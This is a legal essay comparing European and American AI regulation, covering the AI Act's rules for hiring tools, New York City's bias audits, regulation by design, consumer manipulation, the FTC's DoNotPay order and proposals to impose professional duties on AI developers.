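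The AI Act settles most of these questions in advance. It lists employment as a high-risk area. Systems in listed areas are exempt if they pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people, as this tool does. From December 2027, the seller will have to test and document the tool before putting it on the EU market, and the employer will have to assign people to oversee it. The seller can usually certify its own compliance. If the tool also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the existing workplace ban would apply, since the Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment. Apart from that ban, applicants must rely on older law until December 2027, including their right under the General Data Protection Regulation not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions.

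Throughout the United States, federal civil rights law lets job applicants sue over a practice that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, unless the employer can justify it. This applies whether a person or a program does the excluding. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, pursue a claim against Workday, which makes screening software, and did not rule out claims against employers. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disproportionate-effect cases low priority, but private lawsuits can continue.

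State and city rules vary more. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. The Texas statute forbids only AI developed with the intent to discriminate. An unintentionally biased hiring tool could therefore violate the Illinois law but comply with the Texas one.

New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses such a tool, and notice to applicants. It goes further than the EU in requiring an outside auditor, and it began enforcing its rule earlier, in 2023. But Mei and Sag point out that employers choose the auditor, decide what to do about the results and have to publish only a summary. The rule is also easy to avoid. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit results from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers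 largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it.

### Hard law in Europe, soft law in America?

In 2022, most of the AI documents DiMatteo compared were soft law in each jurisdiction. He could hardly have drawn the simple contrast between European hard law and American soft law that the AI Act and the White House commitments suggest.

Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, supports the contrast with a computer analysis of word use. He finds that the AI Act often uses terms such as "compliance", "provider" and "conformity", while the American texts, four of President Trump's executive orders, more often use "promote", "national" and "leadership". But an order to federal agencies will read differently from a product safety law in any country. The difference would probably have been much smaller if he had used the Texas, California and Colorado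 statutes.

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, include the American states in their comparison and nearly reverse the contrast between Europe and the United States. They find that the states are highly active in making binding rules, and conclude that the American approach is "more stringent in practice" because it is easier to enforce than the AI Act. States can also learn from one another's experiments, whereas the EU has committed itself to one comprehensive design.

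The first half of their argument, that American AI law looks soft only to people who consider federal law alone, is convincing. The claim about stringency is premature because nobody can yet compare enforcement of the Act's high-risk duties, which do not apply until December 2027, and New York's experience shows that a binding American rule can still be weak. The EU's maximum penalties are also higher. A company with annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined 3%, or €300 million, far above California's limit for a single violation.

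Bowen and Lölfing argue that the European and American systems both sort AI by risk, but that the European tiers control entry to the market while the American ones trigger enforcement afterward. This difference in timing fits the hiring tool better than a contrast between hard and soft law does, although New York's advance audit is an exception.

Mei and Sag challenge the European side of the contrast. They accept that EU rules are binding but, unlike most scholars, deny that the rules are "meaningfully rights-based". They argue that the EU uses the language of rights to justify rules that are really meant to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable. In their best example, online misinformation, the EU requires large platforms to reduce "systemic risks", while in the United States the individual right to free speech prevents much regulation.

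They argue persuasively that the AI Act's form owes more to product safety law than to any bill of rights. Their evidence about motive is weaker, because tracing Europe's concern with stability to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 reveals little about what legislators wanted in 2024. A law can also manage risk in order to protect rights. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions about them, which a rejected job applicant could use whatever the legislators' motives were.

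Their argument exposes a problem with DiMatteo's selection of sources. He presents the Council of Europe, whose purpose is to protect human rights, alongside the EU, which began as a common market. Treating the two as one European approach makes EU regulation look closer to human rights law than the AI Act turned out to be.

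## Combining statutes, design rules, consumer law and professional codes

DiMatteo expects several kinds of rules to govern AI. In his 2022 chapter he considers a "basket of regulations" that includes targeted statutes, self-regulation and technical standards. He thinks people will trust AI more if the law prevents or punishes its misuse, so good regulation should help the technology spread. He also expects some companies to build forbidden systems for profit, much as criminals use blockchains to launder money. Voluntary standards would not stop such companies, which is one reason to combine different kinds of rules. In later work he adds consumer law and lawyers' professional codes.

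### Rules built into the system

**Regulation by design** means building legal and ethical requirements into a system's technical construction. DiMatteo takes one version from the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, which suggest giving developers two lists before they start work: a "whitelist" of behaviors the system must always follow and a "blacklist" of behaviors it must never show. For example, a debt-collection chatbot might always have to name the lender and never contact anyone at night.

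DiMatteo's early example is privacy by design. He wants developers to build the requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation into AI systems. Privacy by design is already hard law in the EU, because the regulation requires companies to build data protection into their products. In November 2022 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €265 million for breaking that rule, after the personal data of up to 533 million Facebook users appeared online. DiMatteo presents regulation by design as a way to prevent problems "in the first place", but a design duty prevents little if authorities examine designs only after a leak.

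The lists work best for behavior that an engineer can specify exactly. The chatbot can use a clock to determine when night begins, but "never discriminate" is much harder to program because lawyers disagree about which differences in treatment are unlawful. Modern AI adds to the difficulty because developers train a language model instead of writing out its answers, so they cannot ban a behavior with a line of code. They can train the model against the behavior, filter its output and test for violations, which helps but does not guarantee compliance.

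Howells instead doubts whether businesses will widely adopt protection by design. A statute could require them to adopt it, but vague rules would still not be programmable.

DiMatteo also wants the design process to settle who is responsible when a system fails. He thinks this is easy today because the law can hold liable the people who develop and apply the systems. That is optimistic, since a hospital may use a model from one company, data from another and settings chosen by its own staff, and each party can blame the others. Two years later, in the 2024 preface, DiMatteo and colleagues called the allocation of responsibility among developers, platforms and users the core issue for private law. For superintelligence, DiMatteo suggests that human responsibility alone may not be enough. That idea is risky because a company would have an incentive to shift some of the blame to a machine that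 has no money to pay damages.

### An illegal term on a blockchain

Software can also enforce rules that no legislature would approve. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the phrase "code is law" in 1999, meaning that programmers make rules whenever they decide what a system allows people to do. DiMatteo accepts this as a description and calls programmers "quasi-legislators", but he denies that this makes their rules lawful. If the parties to a contract put an illegal term on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, the program will carry out the term even though it is still illegal, and the parties may have little recourse.

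He is right about the law, but the code changes a good deal in practice. Suppose a lending program charges more interest than the law allows and takes each payment automatically from the borrower's account. Under a paper contract, the borrower could refuse to pay the excess and leave the lender to sue. With the program, the lender already has the money, and the borrower must sue to get it back. If the lender is anonymous, the borrower's legal right may be worthless.

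DiMatteo's reply rebuts blockchain enthusiasts who use the phrase "code is law" to claim independence from the courts, but it does not really address Lessig's warning that private code could displace public values. Regulation by design answers that warning better, because it lets a legislature decide what the code must do. For example, the law could require every automatic lending program to include a way to stop it. In 2023 the EU adopted a rule of this kind for programs that carry out data-sharing agreements, though the Commission later proposed dropping it.

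DiMatteo worries most about governments that might try to evade their own laws. He expects some people to want AI to take over public decisions because democracies are often wasteful and corrupt. He thinks this would put AI above the law and remove the empathy and judgment that governing requires.

### Manipulation and the vulnerable consumer

A chatbot can avoid every blacklisted practice and still talk people into purchases they regret. Consumer law usually asks how an ordinary or reasonable consumer would react to a sales practice. In their preface, DiMatteo and colleagues report, but do not endorse, a suggestion that the law should move to a "vulnerable consumer" standard for AI. They say that consumer law is no longer fit for purpose in some areas, and ask what specialized rules courts and legislatures should create there.

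Suppose an online casino's software detects that a customer bets heavily late at night after a loss, and sends him a bonus at that moment. A court might see nothing wrong if it asked how an ordinary customer would respond to the bonus, but it probably would if it considered this customer's particular weakness.

It is hard to decide who counts as vulnerable. Howells observes that extreme personalization may abolish the category of vulnerable consumers by revealing "how vulnerable we all are". If so, a company that sells to everyone would have to treat every customer as the weakest one, and much ordinary advertising might become unlawful. A narrower rule would make a company liable only for exploiting a weakness its software had detected in a particular person. The casino would then be liable, but a shop that put the same offer in its window would not.

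The editors call for "preemptive regulation" in the preface, but one of them, Howells, warns that regulating too quickly can hinder innovation. He thinks existing law may be enough and trusts courts to find sensible solutions. Still, he concedes that "time may not be on our side" and wants people to start discussing what conduct they expect of AI. He agrees with the preface on the need to prepare, and differs from it mainly on how soon preparation should become legislation.

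DiMatteo's comments on drafting give a better reason for caution than the general appeal to innovation. He notes that the AI Act doesn't define the word "subliminal", and he expects well-advised technology companies to exploit even slight ambiguities in the new laws. A hurried rule could therefore protect consumers poorly as well as hinder business.

The EU is trying to update its general consumer law. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act against unfair commercial practices online, introducing it in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair practices, which each country had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly. It would also add nearly twenty fairly specific duties. Parliament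 and the member states have yet to take positions.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal covers manipulative design, addictive features, personalized prices and AI agents that act on people's behalf. The Commission estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of it but thinks it leaves too much of the work to users. Howells's remarks on "consent fatigue" support this criticism, since people who face endless requests for consent stop reading them.

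This regulation comes years too late to preempt manipulative websites, but it may still be early enough to influence how companies build AI agents that shop on people's behalf. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it protects people well enough when they use these agents or face personalized prices.

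### Legal software in America and Europe

DiMatteo's most direct comparison of American and European practice is in the 2024 chapter he wrote with Infantino. They consider the duties that come with legal AI tools and how legal ethics will affect the AI systems that law firms develop for their own use. The chapter also covers access to justice, and its headings on manipulation include "artificial consent" and dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

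In his introduction, Howells highlights the finding that legal technology is more advanced in the United Kingdom and the United States, partly because of language and the availability of databases, and partly because large firms that can afford the investment dominate those legal markets. None of these reasons is a rule about AI, so a country could copy every American statute on the subject and still not develop comparable legal software.

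Howells wonders whether Ireland, where he works, could help show which factor matters most. The idea is sensible because Ireland shares the English language and the common law with Britain and the United States but has a much smaller legal market. Slower adoption there would point to money and firm size, although one country could not settle the question.

Infantino and DiMatteo's headings on current law separate AI tools for lawyers from AI tools for everyone else. The distinction matters a great deal to consumers, because a lawyer who files a document with invented precedents must answer to the court and a professional regulator, while someone who uses the same tool at home has no lawyer to catch the mistake and no obvious person to blame.

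### DoNotPay and the limits of acting afterward

In October 2022 DiMatteo led a workshop at IE Law School in Spain, which de Elizalde moderated. *Into the new era of Law*, Lawtomation's report of the event, describes the DoNotPay app as his example of AI's success, calls it "the world's first robot lawyer" and repeats the promise that customers could sue anyone "at the press of a button". Those phrases closely follow the company's advertising and may be the reporter's choice rather than his. DiMatteo also named risks, including malpractice, breaches of confidentiality and algorithms that reproduce human bias.

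The State Bar of California had already been investigating DoNotPay for eleven months over allegations that it was practicing law without authorization. In January 2022 the company's chief executive had promised the bar to stop calling the service a robot lawyer. The company kept using the term, according to the complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States. DiMatteo may well not have known about the investigation, the promise or the alleged breach of it.

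DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a general membership and offered help with many legal matters, including divorce settlements, restraining orders and small claims. The FTC alleged that the service asked an assault victim for only a "short phrase" about what had happened, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal features, and the company had retained no lawyers to do so. Its website attributed praise to the *Los Angeles Times*, but it came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site for young people's writing.

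The FTC announced its complaint in September 2024 and approved a final order in January 2025. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order lasts at least 20 years.

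The case supports DiMatteo's confidence in existing law. The FTC relied on a general ban on deceptive practices and needed neither an AI statute nor a definition of AI. In penalizing past conduct, it also imposed an ex ante rule on one company, which must now have its evidence before it advertises.

But DoNotPay had been selling the service since 2019, and $193,000 is the price of only about 900 one-year memberships. The order also restricts the company's claims more than its product. Two advocacy groups asked for more, including audits before and after release, warnings about inaccurate advice and limits on data collection. The FTC refused, reasoning that the company would need evidence before making any claim about performance. That is a fair answer for a company that exaggerates, but the order does not require a company to test a bad product if it describes the product modestly.

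Whether orders of this kind last also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews. It concluded that the alleged facts did not show a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation. It promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, so the DoNotPay order looks less likely to be set aside.

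### Treating AI developers like lawyers

A human lawyer who sent letters without asking for the facts would risk professional discipline, even if their advertising was honest. DiMatteo and de Elizalde argue in the summary of *Governance of Lawyering and Lawyering Governance of AI* that such obligations should extend to AI developers because AI development has become more like a profession. They also think a code based on legal ethics would warn developers about possible liability and give users more reason to trust them.

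They would add fiduciary duties, which the law imposes on people who must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. A duty of care would require developers to design safe systems. A duty of loyalty to customers, users and society would forbid systems that manipulate consumers or democratic governance. A duty of good faith would require developers to create beneficial systems. This duty is the weakest because "beneficial" is as hard to test as the expert group's wording on unintended effects, which DiMatteo himself dismissed.

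DiMatteo and de Elizalde want the codes and duties to serve as a basis for private law, the law under which people sue one another, rather than as "soft law". This would give an AI code more force in a lawsuit than lawyers' own codes usually have in the United States. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, breaking a rule does not in itself entitle a client to sue, although a court may treat it as evidence of carelessness. Lawyers obey their codes largely because a court can take away their licenses.

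AI developers don't have professional licenses that can be revoked. Anyone may write software, and thousands of people may contribute to one model. An American licensing exam for software engineers, introduced in 2013, had 81 candidates over five sittings before its organizers discontinued it. The best solution is to license a few roles instead of the whole workforce. Many engineers work without a license, but a licensed engineer must usually approve the plans for a bridge. A legislature could similarly require a licensed person to approve the release of a high-risk system.

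Existing licensing law may also apply to some AI companies. The American Arbitration Association's *The OpenAI Lawsuit, AI Governance, and Legalweek 2026* (2026) discusses Nippon Life v. OpenAI, a case about a chatbot that allegedly helped a user reopen a settled dispute and generated dozens of filings. One claim is that this was unauthorized practice of law. Even if that claim succeeds, it applies only where AI does the work of a licensed profession, so it could not cover the casino's software.

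Swisher, in *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, doubts that lawyers' ethical rules are ready for AI, because they assume that humans practice law and he expects AI to do most legal work in future. This is a serious problem for the legal profession, but less so for DiMatteo and de Elizalde, who would apply the duties to the people behind the systems.

Loyalty is harder to transfer. A lawyer owes it to a client and normally cannot represent both sides of a dispute. DiMatteo and de Elizalde propose that developers owe it to customers, users and society at once, but an employer that buys hiring software and the applicants it rejects want different things. David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC when it brought the DoNotPay case, argued in 2019 that a similar proposal for social media companies would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. DiMatteo and de Elizalde could reply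 that lawyers also have duties beyond the client, such as not deceiving the court. Developers could likewise have a duty not to manipulate anyone, because no customer or shareholder can legitimately demand manipulation. But the law could impose that prohibition on every company, with little need to call it a duty of loyalty.

Discipline is another gap, because no bar association can suspend an AI developer. California's bar sent DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, and the company confirmed the same day that it had removed the "robot lawyer" claims, but the FTC found them still online that November. Private lawsuits could replace some of this discipline, as DiMatteo and de Elizalde seem to intend, but they come after the harm, and few people would sue over a bad letter. British financial regulation offers a stronger model, in which regulators approve banks' senior managers individually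 and can fine or ban them. An AI regulator with that power could discipline executives without licensing programmers, though a statute would have to create the regulator.

The last difficulty is that AI engineers lack independence from their employers. Most American states forbid non-lawyers to own law firms, partly so that owners cannot overrule a lawyer's professional judgment. An engineer at an AI company works for people who can order the release of a product and dismiss anyone who objects. The best reply is that in-house lawyers are employees too, yet their codes forbid them to help with a fraud and may require them to resign. A similar code would at least give engineers a recognized reason to refuse.

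That answer is more persuasive in America than in Europe. In 2010 the EU's highest court held that in-house lawyers are not independent enough for their advice to stay confidential in the Commission's competition investigations. If European judges doubt the independence of employed lawyers, who have a code and a regulator, they are unlikely to trust an engineer who has only a code. A European version of the proposal would therefore need a statute that protects engineers from dismissal when they refuse to release an unsafe system.
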